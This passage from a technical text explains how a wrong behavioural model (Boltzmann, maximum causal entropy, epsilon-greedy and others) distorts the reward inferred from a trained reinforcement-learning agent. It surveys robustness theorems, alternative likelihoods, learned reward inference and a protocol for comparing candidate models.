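The tester also has to choose the right reference model. If a model was trained with reinforcement learning first for helpfulness and then for mathematics, its log-ratio to the original model combines both rewards, each divided by its own β. To isolate the mathematics reward, the tester needs the checkpoint from between the two stages, which developers often don't publish. Some programs also replace the reference model with the current one during training. If training reaches the optimum in each period between replacements, the log-ratio to the original model after three periods is three times r/β, and an observer who used the β in the code would overestimate every difference in reward by a factor of three.

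## How a wrong likelihood distorts the inferred reward

An observer who overestimates every difference in reward by the same factor still ranks all outcomes correctly. Other mistakes about the agent change the ranking, and some make a bad action look like the best one. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes have which effect. They had human agents in mind, and their theorems assume exact policies and finitely many states and actions, so the applications to trained agents below go beyond what they proved.

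### Two standards for an inferred reward

Suppose the agent turns its true reward R into a policy by some rule g, while the observer assumes a different rule f. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward R̂ for which the assumed rule predicts the policy that the agent really has:

f(R̂) = g(R).

The inferred reward R̂ meets a weak standard if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward R, and a strong standard if it ranks all policies in the same order as R. The weak standard is enough for training a new agent to the optimum in the same environment, but comparing two imperfect policies requires the strong one. The model f is weakly or strongly robust to agents of type g if R̂ meets the corresponding standard for every possible R.

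Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of three operations turns one into the other: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. The ranking is guaranteed only for the dynamics and discount factor used in the inference, but it still holds if the starting states change.

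### What each model tolerates

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that each action's Q-value is ln π(a|s)/β plus a constant for the state, so the agent's most probable action always gets the highest value. For agents that give every action some probability, the Boltzmann model is therefore weakly robust exactly when the most probable actions in each state are the optimal ones. How the agent divides the remaining probability among the other actions doesn't matter. If two actions are both optimal, the agent must take them equally often, or the observer will wrongly conclude that only one is optimal.

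The strong standard is much harder to meet. Shaping shifts all of a state's Q-values equally, and moving reward between next states leaves the Q-values unchanged, so neither affects a Boltzmann-rational policy. Multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as rescaling β. The Boltzmann model is therefore strongly robust only to a wrong β, and by the same reasoning, maximum causal entropy is strongly robust only to a wrong α. The true β or α may depend on the reward, as when soft actor-critic tunes its own temperature, but it must be the same in every state.

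Skalse and Abate give no simple weak condition for maximum causal entropy because they found it hard to express intuitively, but the inversion formula suggests one. Apart from shaping, the inferred reward is α ln π(a|s), so its optimal policies maximise the expected discounted sum of the agent's log-probabilities. Without discounting or randomness in the environment, the best path under this reward is the agent's most probable complete path. Under the reward inferred with the Boltzmann model, the best action at each step is the agent's most probable action, and following these actions can produce a different path.

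The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. It uses only the set of optimal actions in each state, and rewards that share those sets can rank the remaining policies differently. It therefore fails the strong standard even for an optimal agent, except when there is one state with two actions, an exception Skalse and Abate add in their longer article. It meets the weak standard only if the agent takes all the optimal actions and no others. This is less of a problem in practice because a tester who has the action probabilities can keep only the most probable action in each state. If there are no ties, that turns an epsilon-greedy agent with correct values into an optimal one.

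### Robustness by type of agent

The table applies these conditions to idealised agents.

| Agent | Read with the Boltzmann model | Read with maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration and accurate values | Full ranking correct, even if β is wrong | Optimal policy can be wrong |
| Soft-optimal agent | Optimal policy can be wrong | Full ranking correct, even if α is wrong |
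| Epsilon-greedy agent with correct values and no ties | Optimal policy correct, ranking generally wrong | Optimal policy can be wrong if episodes vary in length |
| PPO agent | Optimal policy correct only if the favourite action is optimal in every state | Optimal policy correct only if it has the highest expected sum of log-probabilities |

The epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and Q-values of 1, 0.9 and 0 has log-odds of 3.33 for the best action over either alternative. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann policy with β = 10 therefore infers that both alternatives are worth 0.33 less than the best action. The observer identifies the best action correctly but values the other two equally, although their Q-values are 0.1 and 1 below the best.

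The inferred reward therefore ranks some policies in the wrong order. A policy that always takes the second action earns 0.9, and one that splits its choices evenly between the first and third earns 0.5. Under the inferred reward, the first policy falls short of the best by 0.33 and the second by only 0.17. If someone later disables the best action, the inferred reward gives a new agent no reason to prefer the second action to the disastrous third.

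Maximum causal entropy can lead an observer to infer the wrong optimal policy for an ε-greedy agent. Suppose the agent has four actions and ε = 0.1, and needs 60 correct moves to reach its goal, but one action at the start ends the episode. The agent follows the complete path to the goal with probability 0.925⁶⁰, or 0.9%, and quits at once with probability 2.5%. Without discounting, the observer infers that quitting is best, because they attribute part of the agent's persistence to the entropy it collects along the way. If all episodes had the same length, this error would disappear because the correct path would be the most probable one.

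The Boltzmann observer fails the weak test on the earlier soft-optimal agent, which nearly always gave up an immediate reward of 1 to choose among 100 actions worth 0.9 each. A new agent trained on the inferred reward would always choose the lower reward.

Lowering the temperature α below 0.022 fixes this example, because the entropy bonus then no longer outweighs the difference of 0.1. In longer problems, α may have to be much lower. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, entropy bonuses from later steps can shift a comparison between two actions by up to 1.37 in reward units, so only gaps larger than that are certain to keep the right sign.

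The opposite mistake, assuming maximum causal entropy when the agent is Boltzmann-rational, can be just as bad. Suppose the agent faces the same choice, but the 100 actions are now worth 1.1 each, so continuing is optimal. The observer subtracts 0.46 for the freedom to choose among them, infers a reward of 0.64, and concludes that the agent should have taken the immediate reward of 1.

Under the Boltzmann model, a PPO agent meets the weak standard only where its most probable action is the best one, and even training to the fixed point of a one-step entropy bonus doesn't ensure that. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 now or go on to a choice among 100 actions, one of which gives 1.1 and the others 0.7. At α = 0.1 it would pick the best of the 100 only 36% of the time, so going on would give it 0.84 on average. It therefore prefers to take the 1, and the observer infers that going on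 is worth 0.16 less than taking the 1, when the best later action makes it worth 0.1 more. If training stops before the fixed point, an agent can also favour an action just because training reinforced it first.

Most PPO agents cannot meet the strong standard, because it requires one β for all states. Differences in how often the agent visited each state during training are enough to violate this requirement.

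The weak standard is easy to check for the Boltzmann model. The optimal policy for the inferred reward takes the agent's most probable action in every state, so a tester can run the agent that way and compare its return with the best known return. The shortfall is what a perfectly trained successor would lose by optimising the inferred reward instead of the true one. The tester could therefore have copied the inferred reward's best policy for the original environment from the agent, without inferring a reward. The reward is useful for judging other policies or training in other environments, and the weak standard covers neither use.

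### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

None of the three models is even weakly robust to a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why with a three-state example in which the agent can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. Adding γ₁x to the reward for entering s₁ and subtracting x from the reward for leaving it doesn't change the value of any route from s₀ when the discount factor is γ₁, so an observer who assumes γ₁ can't determine x from behaviour. With a discount factor of γ₂, the route through s₁ gains (γ₁ − γ₂)x, and a large enough x reverses the agent's choice of route.

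How much this matters depends on how the algorithm sets x. If the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98 and the algorithm keeps x around 1, the distortion is 0.01. But using α ln π as the reward is equivalent to shaping by the agent's whole value function, which can differ by 50 between states when rewards are around 1 per step. The same 0.01 error in the discount factor would then add 0.5 to the reward for entering the more valuable state.

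An observer can read a trained agent's discount factor from its code but can easily misapply it. If the agent holds each action for four frames and the code discounts by 0.99 per decision, an observer who models every frame and also uses 0.99 is discounting by 0.96 per decision. The problem is worse for agents that don't discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

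Wrong dynamics cause a similar failure. Suppose that in a grid, a move to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward gives 3 for going straight and 0 for going diagonally, while another gives −3 for going straight and 3 for going diagonally. Both average 1, so the agent behaves identically under either reward. In a grid without slipping, the first reward gives 3 for moving right and the second gives −3. An observer who assumes the wrong slip rate when inferring the reward can't tell which of these cases applies. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action rules out this pair, though shaping still depends on the dynamics.

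### How large the error can be

In their first paper, Skalse and Abate classified an inferred reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, and expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct optimal policies. In their 2024 paper, they measure the size of the error. They replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and by moving reward between next states, rescale it to length 1, and take half the distance between the two rescaled rewards. This measure is 0 if the original rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It also bounds the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward, up to a constant.

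With this distance, even a very small error in the discount factor or dynamics can put the inferred reward 0.5 or more from the true reward. That is a large error. The paper describes 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards, although by the formula it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart.

Skalse and Abate also consider agents whose policies differ only slightly from the model's predictions. They prove that the observer's error stays below ε for every agent within δ of the model if and only if the model maps any two rewards more than ε apart to policies more than δ apart. No continuous model meets this condition when ε is below 1 and δ is positive, and both softmax models are continuous.

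Their example compares a tiny reward with its negative. With β = 10 and two actions whose rewards differ by 0.001, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes the better action 50.25% of the time. If the reward is reversed, it takes that same action 49.75% of the time. The policies are almost the same, but the rewards are as far apart as possible. Telling them apart would take tens of thousands of observed choices.

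Setting a minimum length for the reward after removing shaping helps, and so does setting a maximum. Requiring a certain length without first removing shaping doesn't, because shaping can supply nearly all the length while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny. With a gap of at least 0.1 between two actions and β = 10, the agent takes the better action at least 73% of the time, so a small change in its probabilities can't reverse the preference.

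These limits may still allow large errors for confident agents. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 100 and Q-values of 1, 0.9 and 0 has action probabilities within 0.00004 of those of an epsilon-greedy agent with the same Q-values and ε = 0.0001. A Boltzmann observer recovers the exact reward differences from the first agent. For the second, it infers a reward 0.46 away from the true one, because it treats the two inferior actions as equally bad. The distance stays at 0.46 for any smaller positive ε.

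The inferred reward depends on the logarithms of a policy's probabilities, so the probabilities themselves are a poor measure of whether the policy is close enough to the model. Even small errors in log-probabilities can grow. The bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* multiplies them by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, and by factors that depend on how well the data cover the environment.

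### Why the worst case may not happen

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case. A single pair of rewards can make a model count as not robust, but the observer may know that such rewards are unlikely. If the model is robust on some set of plausible rewards, and the algorithm chooses only from that set, then the inference succeeds at least 95% of the time when the set has a 95% probability of containing the true reward.

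Restricting the rewards helps with some errors more than others. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount factor may do no harm if the reward is known to be nonzero for only one transition, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. But a restriction doesn't ensure that the action an agent takes most often is optimal. In the soft-optimal example, suppose the observer knows that the later actions are worth either 0.9 or 1.5. The Boltzmann model predicts that the agent will go on 27% of the time if they are worth 0.9 and 99% of the time if they are worth 1.5. The agent goes on 97% of the time, so the observer confidently picks 1.5, although the true value is 0.9.

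Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a more optimistic theorem. They first show that with continuous actions, an agent very close to the assumed model can still lead the observer to a badly wrong reward. Their construction changes the agent's probabilities only in narrow spikes around the exact actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. They then assume that every action's log-probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters θ, with curvature at least c, and prove that

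average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence from the agent to the model under the true reward.

The proof uses the fact that no reward can make the model predict the agent better than the agent's own probabilities do. Moving from the true reward to the fitted one therefore improves the average log-likelihood by at most the KL divergence. Because the log-likelihood is strongly concave, the improvement would be large if the fitted reward were far from the true one, so the bound also limits the distance between them.

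The size of c matters a lot for trained agents. For a Boltzmann choice between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the curvature with respect to the reward gap is β²p(1 − p). Suppose β = 10 and the KL divergence is 0.01 nats. If the observer considers only gaps up to 0.1, c is about 20 and the error is at most 0.03. If the observer allows gaps up to 1, c falls to 0.0045 and the bound rises to 2.1, which is larger than any possible error. The theorem therefore gives little information about agents that are nearly certain of their choices.

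Their bound for a wrong discount factor has a similar weakness. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it allows a KL divergence of 400 nats. Skalse and Abate also object to the theorem because it assumes that only one reward fits best, and because it measures the distance between parameters, which can be tiny for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders.

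Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In all their tests, the reward error grew no faster than in proportion to the KL divergence, and a small divergence never came with a large error. Some tests used three gridworlds where agents had a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction and the only unknown was the reward for reaching the goal. The simulated agents underestimated that chance or cared too little about later rewards. Other tests used a version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad. There, the observer's model was a near-optimal soft actor-critic policy, and one set of demonstrators consisted of policies whose training was stopped early.

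Of these tests, the one with half-trained landers is closest to the case of a trained agent. But the observer had to infer only a single number, and it compared one trained policy with others from the same kind of training. It therefore didn't have to choose a softmax formula, and it avoided most of the ambiguity of an unrestricted reward.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found larger errors when the observer used the wrong formula. They simulated several kinds of irrational people and compared inference under the correct model with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. In random environments and a driving task, using the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than changing the type of irrationality did. In one gridworld, a short-sighted agent went to a poor reward nearby because it couldn't see the better one further away, and the Boltzmann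 observer inferred that the two rewards must be similar.

That comparison kept β fixed, and fitting it can remove some of the harm. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, a fitted β offset much of the effect of steep discounting, but not the effect of distorted beliefs about chance. But fitting β can't change which action the agent prefers. If the tester fitted the Boltzmann model to the soft-optimal agent in the 100-action example using the true reward, the best β would be −36, and a negative β from a competent agent is a clear sign that the model has the wrong form.

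In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measure the damage as lost performance rather than as error in the reward parameters. They infer a reward, assumed to be a weighted sum of known features, from a soft-optimal expert acting under several dynamics. If the expert isn't soft-optimal at the assumed temperature, their guarantees for new dynamics still hold, with an added error proportional to how far the expert's reward plus entropy falls below the maximum achievable.

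That shortfall can be small even when the log-odds are badly wrong. The soft actor-critic agent that swerves only to the right loses almost none of its objective, although its log-probabilities make a left swerve look far worse. If the only features were reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, the observer couldn't wrongly infer a dislike of swerving left, because no weighting of those features could express it. This protection requires a feature list that includes everything the agent's reward depends on.

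## Choosing another likelihood

If the checks show that neither softmax model fits an agent, the observer can replace the likelihood with another formula, chosen to account for the misfit, or with a mapping learned from agents whose rewards the observer knows. If the agent is still training, its updates are also evidence about the reward.

### Formulas for particular misfits

In the table, n is the number of actions.

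| Likelihood | Probability of each action | What it repairs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 1 − ε split among the best actions, ε split among the others | Errors unrelated to value | All information about the size of gaps |
| Softmax with uniform errors | (1 − ε) softmax(βQ) + ε/n | Rare, disastrous actions | Information about large gaps |
| State-dependent temperature | softmax(β(s)Q) | Uneven training across states | Comparisons of gaps between states |
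| Softmax of the policy's own values | softmax(βQ^π) | One-step entropy bonuses | Unique predictions in new environments |
| Tsallis entropy | max(Q/α − τ(s), 0) | Actions the agent never takes | Tolerance of any unexpected action |

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses the epsilon-greedy formula to judge whether an object moving around a grid is an agent heading for one of four coloured balloons or a device reacting to the cell in front of it. (Its ε is the probability of a suboptimal action, so it is slightly smaller than a DQN's ε.) The method doesn't require a known ε, because the likelihood has a simple average over all values of ε. If k of T actions are suboptimal, the average of (1 − ε)^(T−k) ε^k is 1/[(T + 1) C(T, k)], where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from T. For 5 mistakes in 100 decisions, this average is only 2.9 nats worse than the likelihood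 at the best ε.

When the object went straight to a balloon, its path was 6.9 nats more probable under the agent model than under the device model. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, its path was 11.5 nats more probable under the agent model. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was 19.5 nats more probable under the device model. The experimenters chose these paths themselves, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the tests used only small gridworlds, so they don't show how well the formula fits trained agents. The device model is still a useful baseline, since a likelihood based on goals should predict an agent better than a model without goals.

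The formula also handles a reward of zero better than a list of inequalities does. Such a reward makes every action optimal, so with four actions the formula gives each a probability of 1/4. The agent's behavior is therefore less likely under a reward of zero than under any reward that favors the actions it usually takes.

**Uniform errors.** Adding uniform errors to a softmax limits how much a single action can affect the inference. In the earlier example, with Q-values of 1, 0.9 and 0 and ε = 0.01, one disastrous action lowered the log-likelihood of the best softmax by 33 nats. The mixture gives every action a probability of at least 0.01/3, so no action can lower the log-likelihood by more than 5.7 nats. But with β = 33, the log-odds stop rising at a gap of about 0.3, so the observer can't distinguish a gap of 0.3 from a gap of 3. The mixture becomes an ordinary softmax at ε = 0 and approaches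 the epsilon-greedy formula as β grows, so fitting both parameters shows which of the two is closer to the policy.

**Temperatures that vary by state.** Fitting a separate β for each state can correct the misfit for a PPO agent that trained more in some states than in others, but it discards a lot of evidence. If each state has two actions, a free β(s) can match the log-odds exactly under any reward that ranks the two actions correctly, so the agent's confidence is no longer evidence of how much a choice matters. A simpler version, β(s) = cN(s)^k, where N(s) is the number of training visits, adds only one parameter, k, to the usual model. In the earlier example of ordinary policy gradient, a hundredfold difference in visits gave β values of 3.7 and 14, which corresponds to k = 0.29. The tester needs visit counts from training, or an estimate of them from saved checkpoints.

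**The policy's own values.** The softmax of Q^π has an inversion formula much like the one for soft-optimal agents. Averaging the fixed-point equation over the policy's choices and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = α ln π(a|s) + αH(s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where H(s) is the policy's entropy in state s and V can again be any function of the state. The only new term is αH(s). In the example with actions A and B, it restores the 0.46 that a soft-optimal observer wrongly subtracts, so the inferred reward for the later actions is the correct 0.90.

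This correction needs only the action probabilities. Predicting the behaviour of an agent trained in a new environment is harder, because the observer has to find a policy that is a softmax of its own values, and more than one such policy may exist.

Changing the regulariser, the term that rewards randomness during training, changes the formula for the optimal policy. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2017) replaces the entropy bonus −α ln π(a|s) with (α/2)(1 − π(a|s)). The optimal policy is then max(Q/α − τ(s), 0), where Q includes the later bonuses and the threshold τ(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Actions with Q/α at or below the threshold get zero probability. With Q-values of 1, 0.9 and 0 and α = 0.2, for example, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. For any two actions with nonzero probability, the difference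 between their probabilities is the gap between their Q-values divided by α, so plotting probability differences against gaps gives a straight line, as plotting log-odds against gaps does for a softmax.

The Tsallis bonus is also less sensitive to the number of actions. At α = 0.1, a free choice among 100 equal actions adds 0.05 to a state's value, compared with 0.46 for ordinary entropy. An agent trained with the Tsallis bonus would choose B about 25% of the time, whereas one trained with ordinary entropy would choose it 97% of the time.

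*Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a family of such policies indexed by q. The policy is a softmax as q approaches 1, has the form above at q = 2, and becomes nearly greedy when q is large. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that many regularisers outside this family also give some actions zero probability, and that the regularisation coefficient controls how many actions keep a nonzero probability.

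Likelihoods based on Tsallis entropy, which can give some actions zero probability, suit agents trained with that entropy, such as those in *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018). They suit most other policy networks poorly, because a softmax output layer gives every action some probability. If the agent takes a single action to which the model gives zero probability, the likelihood of all the data becomes zero. Mixing a small uniform probability over all actions into the model prevents this.

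### Learning the likelihood from reference agents

Instead of choosing a formula, a tester with the training code can also train hundreds of agents on different known rewards and learn how reward and behaviour are related. Latent policy gradients, described earlier, learned to predict behaviour from reward, but a tester who wants to infer a reward needs to go from behaviour to reward.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, did this with simulated people in random 14-by-14 gridworlds. They first trained a network on 7,000 policies with known rewards to predict a policy from a reward. The network's layers imitated the steps of value iteration, so it acted as a learned planner. For each of another 1,000 policies, they then searched for the reward that made the network predict that policy.

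The demonstrators were an optimal planner, five biased ones (for example, short-sighted or overconfident), and a Boltzmann-noisy version of each. An optimal planner then followed the inferred reward, and the table shows how much of the maximum reward it earned. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls moved.

| Planner used to infer the reward | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
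|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network imitating an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 61.3% |
| Network imitating a Boltzmann agent | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 59.8% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 62.0% |
| Exact soft value iteration | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 25.7% |
| Network and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network, citing the drop from 98.1% to 86.9%. Their conclusion holds when the exact planner is nearly right, but for the Boltzmann demonstrator the same planner recovered only 8.7%. Averaged over all demonstrators, the learned planner did better.

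Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, drop the planner and train a network to predict reward directly from behaviour. One part of the network summarises a set of trajectories, and another uses this summary to predict the reward in a given state. Training minimises the squared error on states with known rewards, which the demonstrator need not have visited.

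They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations per task in most experiments, and 10,000 labelled states per task. They scored policies on a scale where 1 means the arm or object is at the goal and 0 means it is as far away as at the start. In one experiment, the task was to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Three imitation methods scored 0 or lower.

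In a harder test, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal:

| Labelled data | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 tasks, 100 states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Schwarzer and colleagues also built a version that takes as input the exact action probabilities in every cell of a grid, the kind of data a tester has for a trained agent. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, with 5,000 training policies, it came close to the maximum and matched or beat the two-stage method for every kind of demonstrator.

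All of these demonstrators were scripts or exact planners. Apparently no one has yet tried the method on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which would take at least one training run for each of the 1,280 tasks. The main errors in the robot experiments came from gaps in the labelled states. Policies trained on the inferred reward sometimes found unlabelled regions where the network wrongly predicted a high reward. The labels should therefore cover everywhere a new agent might go, not just the states the reference agents visit.

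Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction converges to the average of the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their probability in the training set. If two rewards differ only by shaping and produce the same policy, the network returns a weighted average of the two. The weights depend on the choice of reference rewards, because the agent's behaviour can't distinguish between them.

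The proof also assumes that the agent under study comes from the same distribution as the reference agents. The tester should therefore train the reference agents with the same algorithm, network architecture, length of training and environments as that agent, and include several random seeds. Even then, the method can miss a goal that an agent learned by mistake. Suppose the reference agents all train like the earlier cheese-seeking maze agent, and many learn to go to the top right corner instead. The tester labels them all with the cheese reward, so the inference network learns to output "cheese" even for an agent heading to an empty corner. This correctly identifies the training reward but not the goal the agent pursues. Adding reference agents that were rewarded for reaching the corner, and testing all of them with the cheese elsewhere, would help, but the tester can only do this after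 identifying the corner as a possible goal.

### Agents that are still learning

A policy's updates can reveal preferences that its current probabilities hide. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that each update moves the policy's parameters along the gradient of expected reward:

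change in parameters = learning rate × G × w.

Here w holds the unknown reward weights, and each column of G is the gradient of one feature's expected discounted total. A tester with the checkpoints and learning rates can compute G and find w by least squares, without assuming a temperature or a finished training run.

The earlier policy-gradient agent, for example, got stuck on the second-best of three actions, whose rewards were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If it currently takes them with probabilities of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, a Boltzmann observer would rank the second action first. Dividing the next change in each logit by the step size and the action's probability gives advantages of 0.106, 0.006 and −0.794, which differ from each other by exactly as much as the rewards do.

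In practice, the tester has to estimate G from samples. Ramponi and colleagues' bound on the error shrinks with more trajectories, but observing more updates cannot eliminate the error if each gradient estimate stays noisy. The method also needs updates from before the policy reaches the optimum, where the gradient is zero and carries no information. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's gradient separately, and PPO clips it, so the tester should use the program's actual update rule in place of the plain gradient.

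Without checkpoints, an observer has to reconstruct the policies from behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) groups B successive trajectories, fits one policy to each group, and trains a network to find the reward that explains the changes between groups. The method assumes that the learning rate is small and known. Larger groups reduce sampling error but mix policies that differ more. The paper's guarantee is very weak for long horizons. At γ = 0.99, it is uninformative unless the largest change in the policy per update, measured as a difference in probability and multiplied by B − 1, is below about 0.0025.

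### Comparing the candidates

Reference agents also allow a fair comparison between likelihoods, and this takes far fewer of them than learning the whole mapping:

1. Train agents with the same recipe on varied, known rewards, and set some of the agents aside.
2. Fit each candidate's noise parameters, such as ε, β or k, to the remaining agents using their true rewards. Then freeze these parameters.
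3. On the agents set aside, compute the average log-probability that each candidate gives to their actions under the true reward. Subtract the score of a uniform guess, as MacDermott and colleagues do, and compare the result with the score of the agent's own probabilities, which no model can beat.
4. Repeat step 3 with wrong rewards, such as those of the other agents, and record how often the true reward scores highest.
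5. Compare the candidates agent by agent. Thousands of steps from one agent are not independent evidence, so a candidate that wins on nine agents out of ten is a safer choice than one that wins only on the average over steps.

Step 4 matters because a flexible noise model can predict behaviour well while leaving nothing for the reward to explain. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the network that learned the planner and the rewards together predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions best, at 72.4%, but recovered only 2.6% of the reward. Exact soft value iteration had the worst predictions, at 25.7%, and recovered 98.1%. (Many states had several equally good actions, which lowers the accuracy of even a correct model.)

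*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's reward from its planner, the process that turns the reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, if only by ignoring the reward. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because the simplest ones include a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs the observed policy, and a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. An agent that maximises a reward also behaves exactly like one that minimises its negative, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily resolve this, because the wrong planner can match its behaviour in all of them.

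Further assumptions have to come from outside the behaviour. For a trained agent, the code shows that training pushed the reward up, which is a good reason to reject the reversed explanation. The reference agents show what kinds of mistakes the training recipe produces. The tester should therefore keep the noise parameters from step 2 fixed when inferring the reward of the agent under study. If they were refitted, an unexpected action could be attributed to a low β(s) in that state instead of a different reward.
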